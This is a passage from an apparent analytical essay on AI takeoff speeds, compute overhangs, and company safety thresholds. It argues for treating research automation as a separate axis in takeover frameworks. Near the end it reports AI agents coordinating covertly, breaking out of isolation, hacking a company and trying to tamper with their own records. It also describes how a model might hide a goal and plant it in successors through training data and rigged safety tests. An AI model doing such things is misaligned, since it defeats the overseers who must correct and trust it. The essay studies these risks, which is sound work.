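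Byrnes thinks this history supports a sudden takeoff, because researchers get most of a method's benefit soon after they find the main idea, but his own figures are evidence against this. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, 600 times less. He tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of the chips and 8 to better data. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100, and people took seven years to find those improvements even though they already had the transformer and a working model.

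Byrnes argues that a brain-like method wouldn't depend on training data in the same way, which would remove the factor of 8. He also argues that experiments would take so little compute that researchers could find the remaining improvements much faster. Both points are reasonable for the method he imagines, but nobody can check them until someone builds it.

### Reasoning models

A more recent change of method did make progress faster. In 2024, companies began releasing reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that on three of four measures of capability, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, reasoning models brought an immediate jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before.

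The change in time horizon was particularly large. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons used to double about every seven months, growing roughly 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, they doubled about every 3.5 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. After two years at the faster pace, time horizons were about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend, so companies gained about two extra years of progress without increasing their compute any faster than before.

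People did nearly all of the research behind reasoning models, which are the clearest real example of a new human-made method speeding up progress across several important abilities. But the gain arrived over two years and roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, which is much less than a takeoff. Companies also sold weaker reasoning models before stronger ones, so the public could see what was happening.

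Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the acceleration, because the ECI trend became steeper in early 2024, months before the first reasoning models came out that September. The gains may also be narrower than they look, since three of Epoch AI's four measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

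This kind of boost can also run out. At first, reinforcement learning used only a small part of training compute, so companies could expand it quickly. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows no such slowdown at the company by October 2026, but by then AI was probably helping to sustain the pace.

### Whether weaker versions come first

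In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gives a general reason to doubt sudden jumps. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already be valuable enough to transform the world, so the economy would have changed enormously by the time the most powerful systems arrived.

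If this is right, people are also unlikely to do most of the research throughout a fast takeoff. The weaker versions would include AI that is nearly as good at research as the best humans. Companies would use it for research, and gradual progress would give them time to automate more of the work.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions of a new method come first but denied that they have nearly as much effect. He gave three examples. An hour before physicists produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, their uranium pile was almost good enough but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery humans have, but less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

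Christiano responds to the last example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and so will find useful versions at every stage. AI Impacts' survey gives this some support, since jumps were less common in measures of a technology's main purpose than in measures of secondary features, such as the size of ships. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison with chimpanzees still shows that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability.

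Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about the facts of recent cases. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a case where a small amount of new technology broke the trend. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

Since 2021, language models have developed much as Christiano expected, with each generation a somewhat better version of a product that many people already used. This is weak evidence about how a completely different method would develop. That would depend mainly on whether an unfinished version was useful.

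The low compute requirement makes that more likely. Suppose the finished method can train a human-level system on one graphics card, and an early version needs ten thousand times as much compute. A large laboratory could easily afford the early version. It might have a useful system, and rivals might start copying it, while the small team was still trying to make the method efficient.

Byrnes replies that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the method do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Inefficiency seems a good candidate, since it took years to remove in the case of GPT-2. He may be right that a brain-like method would be easier to fix, particularly as researchers could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. But the history of language models supports Christiano more on this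 point.

### Whether people would find the method first

Byrnes expects people to discover the new method. He compares language models to search engines and programming libraries, which help researchers without becoming researchers. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote, to show that an important discovery can stay hidden for decades despite a large reward. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, so language models may be able to make discoveries that people have missed.

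Researchers looking for a better way to train AI have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works. AI did badly at this in Epoch AI's October 2026 test, so for now people seem more likely to make such a discovery.

The wait for a new method may be short. Alexander estimates it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* with a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If nine years have passed since the last discovery of a certain importance, the chance of going another *x* years without one is 9/(9 + *x*). This gives a 10% chance of a discovery as important as the transformer within one year, 25% within three years and 50% within nine. He thinks the real wait will be shorter because the number of researchers has grown quickly.

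If Todd's extrapolation of Claude's share of research is roughly right, the next discovery on this scale will probably come when AI already does most of the research at leading laboratories. A small team elsewhere could still make the discovery with little help from AI, but it would have to do so before thousands of automated researchers did.

### When the new system starts doing research

Even if people find the method, they may not do the research for much longer, because a system well past human level can do AI research better than they can. People might do all the work until the jump, with AI doing nearly all of it from the next day. Automation would then be low only before takeoff, and the takeoff itself would be an ordinary case of fast progress through automated research.

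How much this case matters depends on the period over which AI's share of the research is measured. Suppose a team spends 30 person-years turning an obscure method into a system as good as the best human researchers. Over the next month, the system does the equivalent of 970 person-years of research and produces superintelligence. AI did none of the research before the jump but 97% of the total. The first figure shows what an outsider could have predicted, while the second better explains why the later progress was so fast.

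Automation made the takeoff in this example fast, even though a human discovery started it. If the team had kept its system away from AI research, 30 people would have needed more than 32 years to do the other 970 person-years of work.

In Byrnes's scenario, the team could take the system from human level to far beyond it by making it larger, running it faster and training it for longer, with perhaps a few more person-years of work. Byrnes agrees that the system could also do excellent research, but thinks this would only shorten an already short period. In the extreme case, a single training run produces superintelligence without AI having done any research, because learning from training isn't the same as designing a better method.

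The objection therefore applies if the discovery takes AI only as far as a good human researcher, and that scenario fails as an example of fast takeoff with low automation throughout. The objection doesn't rule out Byrnes's version, but that version requires an extraordinarily large jump, far larger than the transformer or reinforcement learning produced in one step. The claim that a brain-like method would produce one rests mainly on his judgement that little work would remain after its discovery.

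The smaller discovery still matters for takeover, because it would only need to be large enough to produce the first system that can do research as well as people. A government that tracked the share of research done by AI would see nothing unusual beforehand. Monitoring large data centres would help if the method needed a big training run. If the method could run on a gaming card, outsiders might not notice until some of them encountered the finished system.

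## Fast takeoff from a sudden increase in compute

People could also cause a sudden jump in capabilities without AI doing any research, or anyone discovering a new method, by using a known method with far more compute. They could build new data centres quickly, move their existing chips to one enormous training run, or release chips that a pause or a rule had kept out of training. The last two rely on a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that people could immediately put to a new use to produce a sudden gain.

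### What more compute buys

Across past models, capability has risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each e-fold increase, which multiplies compute by about 2.7, adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If a laboratory uses *k* times as much compute, then

ECI gain = 6.5 × ln *k*

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase is worth about 13 months of progress from all sources.

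The formula may overstate the gain from compute alone, because models trained with more compute have often been newer and used better algorithms. Meta's models allow a rough check, since models in the same family share a design. If they also train on the same amount of text, their training compute is proportional to their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In Epoch AI's scores, the largest model in the first LLaMA family has about nine times the parameters of the smallest and scores about 14 points higher, which fits the formula well. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 50 times the parameters of the smallest but also scores only about 14 points higher, where the formula predicts 25. This suggests that a tenfold increase in compute with unchanged methods might be worth only 8 points, though the evidence is weak because the smaller models' scores are uncertain by several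 points.

It could also be worth more than 15, because a laboratory may already have algorithms that suit larger training runs than it has the compute for. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of such algorithms, in which capability rises with the square of training compute, so ten times the compute has the effect of a hundred times as much.

### Building data centres quickly

Compute already grows very fast. Epoch AI tracks several measures of it:

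| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| OpenAI's total compute, in 2024 and 2025 | 4 times |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| World's stock of AI compute, in 2025 | 3 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5 times |

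Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips partly because they last longer. Their duration has risen about 1.4-fold a year. But Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on current trends the leading companies will reach that limit around 2027.

The leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

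To produce a sudden jump, a company would have to beat these trends by a wide margin, which is very difficult because data centres are slow and expensive to build. One that draws a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million US homes use, takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* for the cost. The builder needs land, permits, specialised equipment and a large power connection. Anthropic's partners are working on five sites at once to avoid waiting for any one of them. Local opposition can also stop a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US data centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

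A company with enough sites would still need chips, and demand for them already exceeds supply. Chipmakers depend on a few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, and on extremely complex lithography machines that print the circuits. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. It estimates that the lithography machines could in theory support another 780 to 870 gigawatts over that period, bringing the total to at most 30 times the 2026 level. Computing power will grow faster than these figures suggest because later chips will do more with each watt, but the increase would still take five years.

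Rapid construction can therefore support fast progress over several years, but it can't produce a surprise within a few months. Outsiders also get warning, because satellite images show large data centres long before they open.

### Progress paid for by revenue

The economic loop, in which better AI earns the money for more compute, can accelerate progress even if people do all the research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, if algorithms, data and chip prices stay the same, the loop keeps accelerating only if a tenfold increase in compute leads to more than a tenfold increase in the money available for compute. Tenfold compute adds about 15 ECI points, so an AI that scores 15 points higher would have to earn more than ten times as much.

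Recent revenue growth has been close to that rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. The loop would need growth of a little under ninefold over a year in which capabilities rise by 14 points.

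But better AI explains only part of this growth. Some of it comes from customers finding new uses for models they already had, and the jump in early 2026 came mainly from Anthropic, which was partly taking business from OpenAI. Compute can also become more expensive. The cost of renting AI chips used to fall by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose by about 30% within four months. After a rise like that, ten times the money buys only 7.7 times the compute. The loop is probably too weak to keep accelerating by itself, though it still speeds up progress.

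Investors can speed up the loop by paying for compute before the revenue exists. In November 2025, when Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with those plans. Most of it works like this:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors and buys the chips or builds the data centre.
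2. Anthropic commits to years of payments for using them, either directly or through a partner that rents the building.
3. Those payments repay the investors.
4. If the payments stop, the chip company Broadcom or Google covers part of the loss.

Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, but charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

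Money raised this quickly still turns into compute slowly. The investors are releasing the money for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages over more than a year, and the data centers take longer to build. A full loop, from a better model to the next one funded by its revenue, probably takes one to three years.

Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, continued fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year. Spending could keep growing that fast for long only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. The revenue loop could then produce a decade of extraordinary growth, but it is unlikely to produce a takeoff that lasts only months.

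### One very large training run

A company can act much faster with chips it already has. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training of released models used 9.6% of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, to generating training data and to models that the companies never released.

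If OpenAI had used all its research compute for final training runs in 2024, those runs would have had about ten times as much compute, which would have added about 15 ECI points. The same calculation gives about 14 points for Z.ai and 10 for MiniMax. Denain and Wu caution that their compute shares measure spending, and that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs. This doesn't weaken the calculation, because chips moved to a final run would be used as fully as the chips already there.

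However, a tenfold increase would take a year. The 10% is a share of a year's spending, so OpenAI couldn't have used the other 90% any sooner. The best models already gain 14 points a year, so a company that spent a year on one giant training run would end up with a model about as good as one that followed the current trend.

A shorter training run gives a smaller but faster jump. OpenAI's largest run in this period was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the midpoints of those ranges give a cost of about $430 million over roughly four months. OpenAI spent about $1.7 billion on research compute in an average four months of that year, so putting all of it into GPT-4.5 would have given the run about four times the compute. That increase is worth 9 points, while today's trend adds just under 5 over the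 same period.

A company could also use the chips that serve its customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its products in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so using all of it would double the size of the run. A government could go further and seize everyone else's chips. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the whole world had about eight times as much. The table combines these figures, though they come from different years.

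| Chips used for one training run | Increase over four months | Gain in ECI points | Increase over a year | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of one company's research chips | 4 times | 9 | 10 times | 15 |
| All of that company's chips | 8 times | 14 | 20 times | 19 |
| All the AI chips in the world | 64 times | 27 | 160 times | 33 |
| *Present trend, for comparison* | | *5* | | *14* |

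The bottom row of chips is a theoretical limit, because the chips differ in make and are spread across many data centres, and nobody has trained a model on anything close to all of them at once. Even a single company's jump in compute is risky. Laboratories normally do a series of smaller "derisking" runs before an expensive one, and a company that stopped its experiments to free up chips would have to go ahead without those tests.

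### Why the jump happens only once

Putting all of a company's chips into one run brings forward progress that would have come later and slows down what follows. The company has no more chips to redirect, so it would need ten times as many to gain another 15 points in the same way. It would also have stopped the experiments that lead to better algorithms. When it went back to its usual division of compute, its runs would at first be only a tenth of the size of the exceptional one. If its total compute quadrupled every year, they would take about 20 months to catch up.

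Todd suggested in spring 2026 that a sudden increase in compute might explain why Claude Mythos Preview seemed to bring six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing training compute at that rate. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration over the year as a whole, but an unusually large training run could still have contributed to the jump with Mythos.

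A single jump could matter a great deal if it took AI past a dangerous threshold. GPT-6 Astra, the top-scoring model in September 2026, had an ECI score of 166. Suppose an AI scoring 176 could break into almost any computer system. On the present trend, people would have about eight months to study increasingly skilled models and repair the systems those models could attack. A 15-point jump would skip all of those models. If the threshold were 206 instead, the same jump would shorten the wait from almost three years to just under two, and people would see a powerful system well before the dangerous one. Nobody knows where such thresholds are, and the ECI measures general performance on benchmarks, so it may not show when a particular ability will appear.

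### Compute released after a pause

A pause can create an overhang if companies keep buying chips while it lasts. Suppose governments limit the size of training runs for two years, and the world's stock of AI compute continues to triple every year. When the limit ends, companies have nine times as much compute, and a run that uses the same share of it as before adds about 14 points.

The jump could be twice as large if governments banned the training of any more capable model but allowed research into algorithms to continue. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, companies would have another ninefold gain to use when a two-year ban ended. The total of about 29 points is close to what two years of ordinary progress would have brought. AI would end up about as capable as it would have been without the ban, but most of the rise would happen in one training run instead of over two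 years.

A pause leads to a sudden jump only if chips keep accumulating and the limit ends all at once. Companies would probably buy fewer chips during a pause, since they build the biggest data centres partly to train better models, though they would still buy some to serve customers. If the world's stock of chips only doubled in two years, the gain from compute would be about 4.5 points. Governments could also lift the limit in stages. If they allowed training runs to triple in size every six months, each step would add at most about 7 points, and people could test one generation of models before companies trained the next.

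### How large the overhang is today

The best argument for a large overhang is that few of the world's chips train the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped laboratories together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and final training probably used only a small part of that. Training runs have also grown more slowly than the supply of chips. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI concluded that training runs had room to grow very quickly again.

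A company can also get more chips quickly by renting them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its competitor xAI had built for itself. This gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips without any construction. But Anthropic already had about four times that many, so by the formula the deal added less than 2 ECI points.

The main argument against a large overhang is that almost none of these chips are idle. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that even record spending isn't buying enough compute to meet demand, and rising rental prices suggest the same. Anyone who wanted chips for a giant training run would have to take them from experiments, paying customers or other companies. Laboratories compete intensely and already choose how large to make their runs. If moving most of their chips into final training brought a big advantage, at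 least one would probably have done it. Laboratories seem to think the experiments are worth more, as one would expect if research depends heavily on experimental compute.

This argument is strong for companies under ordinary commercial pressure, but weaker for a government that believes it is in a race for survival or a company that knows it is close to developing a dangerous or valuable ability. Either might give up a year of research and revenue to reach its goal a few months earlier.

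A second kind of overhang doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to make sacrifices. Once a better model exists, its owner can run it on the chips that were running the old one. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model working at the same time. Millions of copies of a new model could therefore be working within days of the end of its training. No single copy would be more capable as a result, but if the copies pursued goals that humans would reject, millions of them could do far more than one could.

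One company acting alone could roughly double the pace of progress for about four months, and would then fall behind the trend. A government that seized every AI chip in its territory could do much more. The US has received about 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By the calculation in the table, a four-month run on all of it could produce about 25 points, or nearly two years of progress. That run would use only about 46 times the usual compute, which on a logarithmic scale is about two fifths of Davidson's 10,000-fold estimate for a whole takeoff. It could complete a takeoff only if AI had already covered the other three fifths.

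## Whether automation needs its own axis in takeover frameworks

A government that trained one enormous model on every chip it could seize might cause a fast takeoff, as might a laboratory that had handed its research over to AI systems. Most takeover frameworks would group these two cases together, because they classify scenarios by how fast AI improves but not by who does the research. This omission matters only if, at a given speed of takeoff, automation changes how a takeover would happen or what would prevent it.

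### Frameworks for sorting scenarios

A classification from 2021 tells seven takeover scenarios apart using three variables, or axes:

- **Speed:** whether AI capabilities suddenly jump far ahead of the earlier trend.
- **Number of AI actors:** whether a single AI system takes over or many do.
- **Alignment:** how the systems came to have goals that humans would reject. In an outer alignment failure, developers train a system on a bad objective and it learns that objective. In an inner alignment failure, it picks up some other goal during training.

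Christiano wrote three of the scenarios, the researcher Andrew Critch wrote two, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one. The remaining scenario is the classic story, told in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, of a single system that quickly outgrows human control. The classification doesn't cover who does the AI research, so the last column of the table adds what each scenario implies about that.

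| Scenario | Speed | AI actors | Alignment failure | AI's part in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system rapidly becomes superintelligent | Fast | One | Outer or inner | The system improves itself |
| After a breakthrough, several systems become superintelligent within months and divide up the economy | Fast | Many | Outer | Not stated |
| AI systems across society pursue crude targets, and people gradually lose influence | Slow | Many | Outer | Not stated |
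| AI systems learn to make the world look good to people, and finally seize the sensors | Slow | Many | Outer | Not stated |
| AI systems maximise production and use up resources that people need | Slow | Many | Outer | Not stated |
| AI systems with goals nobody chose take control during a crisis, such as a war | Slow | Many | Inner | Not stated, but no intelligence explosion has happened yet |
| One AI buys more compute, does more research and pulls ahead of the rest | Slow | One | Outer or inner | The winning system does its own research |

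AI clearly does the research in only two of the stories. The other five could happen whether people or AI systems did the research. The classification lists six other variables that might matter, including competitive pressure and how similar the AI systems are to one another, but research automation isn't one of them.

A modelling project from 2021 and 2022 comes closer to separating automation from speed. Its diagram of the questions on which forecasts of AI risk depend has two boxes for ways that AI might suddenly improve. One covers a jump around human level without any self-improvement, for instance because researchers find the last missing idea or already have far more hardware than the idea needs. The other covers an intelligence explosion, through either software or hardware. Both boxes feed into a third, for takeoff speed.

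This model therefore includes a fast takeoff that starts with a human discovery, but not a slow takeoff with automated research. If AI does all the research and progress doesn't accelerate, the model shows only that there was no intelligence explosion, just as it would for a laboratory where people did all the research.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, combines automation and speed in a single variable. CFG's *The future of AI* builds five scenarios from two variables. One is whether a single actor dominates advanced AI. The other is "fast" if AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards general-purpose agents, and "gradual" if progress levels off and AI remains more specialised. Neither value covers a case in which AI research is automated but progress is slow.

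Yet CFG's own gradual scenario contains some research automation. In "Plateau", AI coding agents write the automatic graders that companies use to train new models. The models learn to trick these graders instead of mastering their tasks, and progress stalls, partly because of this and partly for lack of data and money. CFG also gives separate projections for research automation and training compute at the end of its study, so it treats automation as worth tracking separately.

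### Thresholds in company safety policies

The leading AI companies publish safety policies with thresholds, which are capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. A company can base a threshold for automated research on how much of the work AI can do, or on how fast progress becomes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a test of each kind, and meeting either one is enough:

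- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in total, so doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. If compute still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times. The test is therefore harder to meet than it sounds, because software progress would have to be three times as fast as usual on a logarithmic scale.

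Anthropic separated the two tests in March 2025, setting one threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work and another for a dramatic acceleration, according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy joins them again. In April 2026 the company also clarified that "doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity.

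OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this for several months. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

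| Threshold | Test of automation | Test of speed | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff | Twice the usual pace, plausibly because of automation | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and have outsiders review its risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as a good engineer for every researcher | None | Strengthen security |
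| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | A model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Google takes a less numerical approach. The research thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are meant to identify when a model's research ability could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. To judge whether a model is close to a threshold, Google may look at how much it has sped up its own research, reasoning that no other group is likely to try much harder. An earlier edition of the framework had separate sets of thresholds for research ability and misalignment, but the current one treats them together.

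Tests of automation and speed can give different results for the same company. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which puts the company close to or past the threshold in its own speed test. But Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, so the company seems much further from meeting its automation test. It would also be far from meeting OpenAI's speed test, which requires a fivefold increase in pace.

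Anthropic's and OpenAI's speed tests would both miss a fast takeoff caused by people. Anthropic counts an acceleration only if automation plausibly explains much of it, and OpenAI counts one only if a model causes it. Both companies also have thresholds for abilities such as making biological weapons. Those thresholds apply however a model was developed, but they don't measure how quickly everything else is changing.

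The automation tests mostly concern what a model could do, whether or not the company uses it that way. The difference between capability and use matters for oversight, because a model that could run a laboratory can't interfere with the laboratory's research if it has no access to that research.

Anthropic covers actual use under a different threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. This threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit serious sabotage. The policy's near-term example is AI used inside an AI company, where it might manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. The threshold doesn't depend on the speed of progress or the share of research that AI does.

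### What an axis has to do

Many things affect how a takeover might go, and a framework with an axis for each would be too complicated to use. A variable deserves its own axis if it can change while the others stay the same, if changing it alters either the route to takeover or the remedy, and if people can observe it, preferably before a takeover begins.

The level of automation can change while the speed of takeoff stays the same. A shortage of experimental compute could slow a fully automated laboratory, and human researchers could suddenly speed up progress by finding a new method. The number of AI actors needn't change with automation either, since one company might automate its research or twenty might.

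Automation is harder to separate from alignment. In the 2021 classification, alignment fails either because the objective was badly chosen or because of an accident of training. When AI research is automated, an earlier model could also deliberately give a later one a bad goal. Automation therefore isn't fully independent of the alignment axis, but the existing axis leaves out this possible cause of takeover.

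### The same speed with more automation

Two laboratories could each take ten years to get from human-level AI to far more capable AI, even if people do most of the research at one and AI systems do 95% of it at the other. A lack of compute for experiments could keep progress slow at the second.

People in the automated laboratory may gradually lose the ability to check the work. Chan and colleagues warn that staff could lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems. For example, someone who spends a week working out why a training run failed learns a lot about how the model behaves, and would miss learning this if an AI system did the job.

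A slow takeoff could make the loss of expertise worse. After six months, the laboratory would still employ people who used to do the research themselves, but many of them would have left after ten years, and their replacements might never have trained a model without AI.

CFG imagines something similar in its fastest scenario. By September 2027, researchers who suggest a new idea often find that the AI has already tested it, and safety researchers rely on AI tools that they don't fully understand. By 2030, the leaders of many organisations mostly just approve what AI recommends. CFG blames the fast pace for the safety researchers' dependence on AI, but a laboratory could also become dependent gradually, because the tools cost less than people.

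Automation also affects the evidence about whether AI is safe. Anthropic warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, so assessors would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the results. An incident in 2026 supports this concern. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. People did discover this, and the agents weren't doing AI research, but agents that do a laboratory's research would have similar opportunities every day.

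The most important difference between the two laboratories is how much AI can influence its successors. Ord points out that automated research could allow one unaligned AI to corrupt all the AI systems that come after it. This might happen as follows:

1. A model acquires a goal that its developers would reject, and hides it.
2. The laboratory asks the model to prepare the training data and safety tests for the next one.
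3. The model adds data that passes on its goal, and designs tests that won't reveal it.
4. The next model does the same for its own successor.

Suppose this process has a 5% chance of beginning in each generation. The chance that it begins within ten generations is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, whether those generations take one year or ten. A slower laboratory could use the extra time to inspect each model more carefully. If that reduced the chance to 1% per generation, the total would fall to about 10%. But the laboratory would still need people who knew how to inspect the models, or AI systems it could trust to do it. In the laboratory where people do the research, a model could still acquire a bad goal by accident, but it would have much less opportunity to pass that goal on.

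Automation could also improve some kinds of oversight. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI. Human staff couldn't read that much. But the plan depends on trusting the AI that reads the logs, and Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

### The same automation at different speeds

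Suppose AI does 95% of the research in both laboratories, but one takes ten years to complete the takeoff and the other six months. Both have the problems just described, but the faster one also leaves people much less time to respond.

Anthropic commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it asks any outside reviewers for comments within 30 days. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for 20 to 40 reports, but a six-month takeoff would leave time for only one or two, and a single review could take up a sixth of that period.

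Warning signs are also less useful in a fast takeoff, and a takeover could even happen before the first serious one. The blog post *takes on takeoff* points out that methods for keeping AI under control may stop working after a sudden jump in capability, and that their earlier success might give people false confidence. Some of these methods use one AI system to supervise a slightly smarter one, so they depend on progress coming in small steps.

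In the slow scenarios of the 2021 classification, people usually get warnings. In one of Christiano's stories, a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results that don't correspond to any revenue. People discover this and improve their monitoring, though such fixes may hide the underlying problem until the AI systems are more powerful.

Speed also affects how far ahead the leading laboratory gets. If capabilities rise by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a laboratory with a six-month lead is 7.5 points ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast and rivals remain six months behind, the gap grows to 75 points. But if rivals also copy new methods ten times as fast, the lead shrinks to about 18 days and the gap stays at 7.5 points. The actual gap would probably fall between these two figures, because copying depends partly on things AI can't easily speed up,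 such as hiring people and buying chips.

Ord expects the gap to widen, which would make it more likely that a single winner takes everything. Chan and colleagues add that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think the others. They also worry that a country might attack a rival to stop it gaining such an advantage.

The remedies differ too. A monthly limit on capability gains, one of several restrictions Ord mentions, would give people time to test each model and prepare for the next. But it wouldn't stop a model from tampering with its successor's training. To prevent that, a laboratory would need measures like those Chan and colleagues propose for overseeing automated research, such as independent auditors inside the company and isolated computer networks.

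Those measures would do little about a dangerous discovery made by people. If a human team trained a powerful system with a method nobody else understood, the world might have only a few weeks to react, even if an auditor could confirm that people had approved every step. Automation and speed therefore each change both how a takeover could happen and what could prevent it.

### Whether people can observe automation

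A company can estimate how much of its research is done by AI, as Anthropic has, but the estimate depends on how the company divides up the work and who grades it. Outsiders usually see only what the company publishes. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report.

Thresholds are also difficult to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the automation threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective assessments than it would like. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay, argues that OpenAI hasn't clearly defined "superhuman research-scientist". The document OpenAI published about GPT-5.5 reports tests by outside organisations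 of the model's biological and hacking abilities, but not of its ability to improve itself.

Speed isn't easy to observe either. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration, and outsiders who see only released models have less evidence.

If automation usually comes before acceleration, a government that tracks automation would get an earlier warning than one that tracks speed. OpenAI calls its test for a superhuman research scientist a leading indicator and its test for faster progress a lagging one. To place a laboratory on an automation axis, a government would only need to know whether people or AI systems do most of the research, not the exact share. Companies could report this reliably if governments required it.

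### The case for a separate axis

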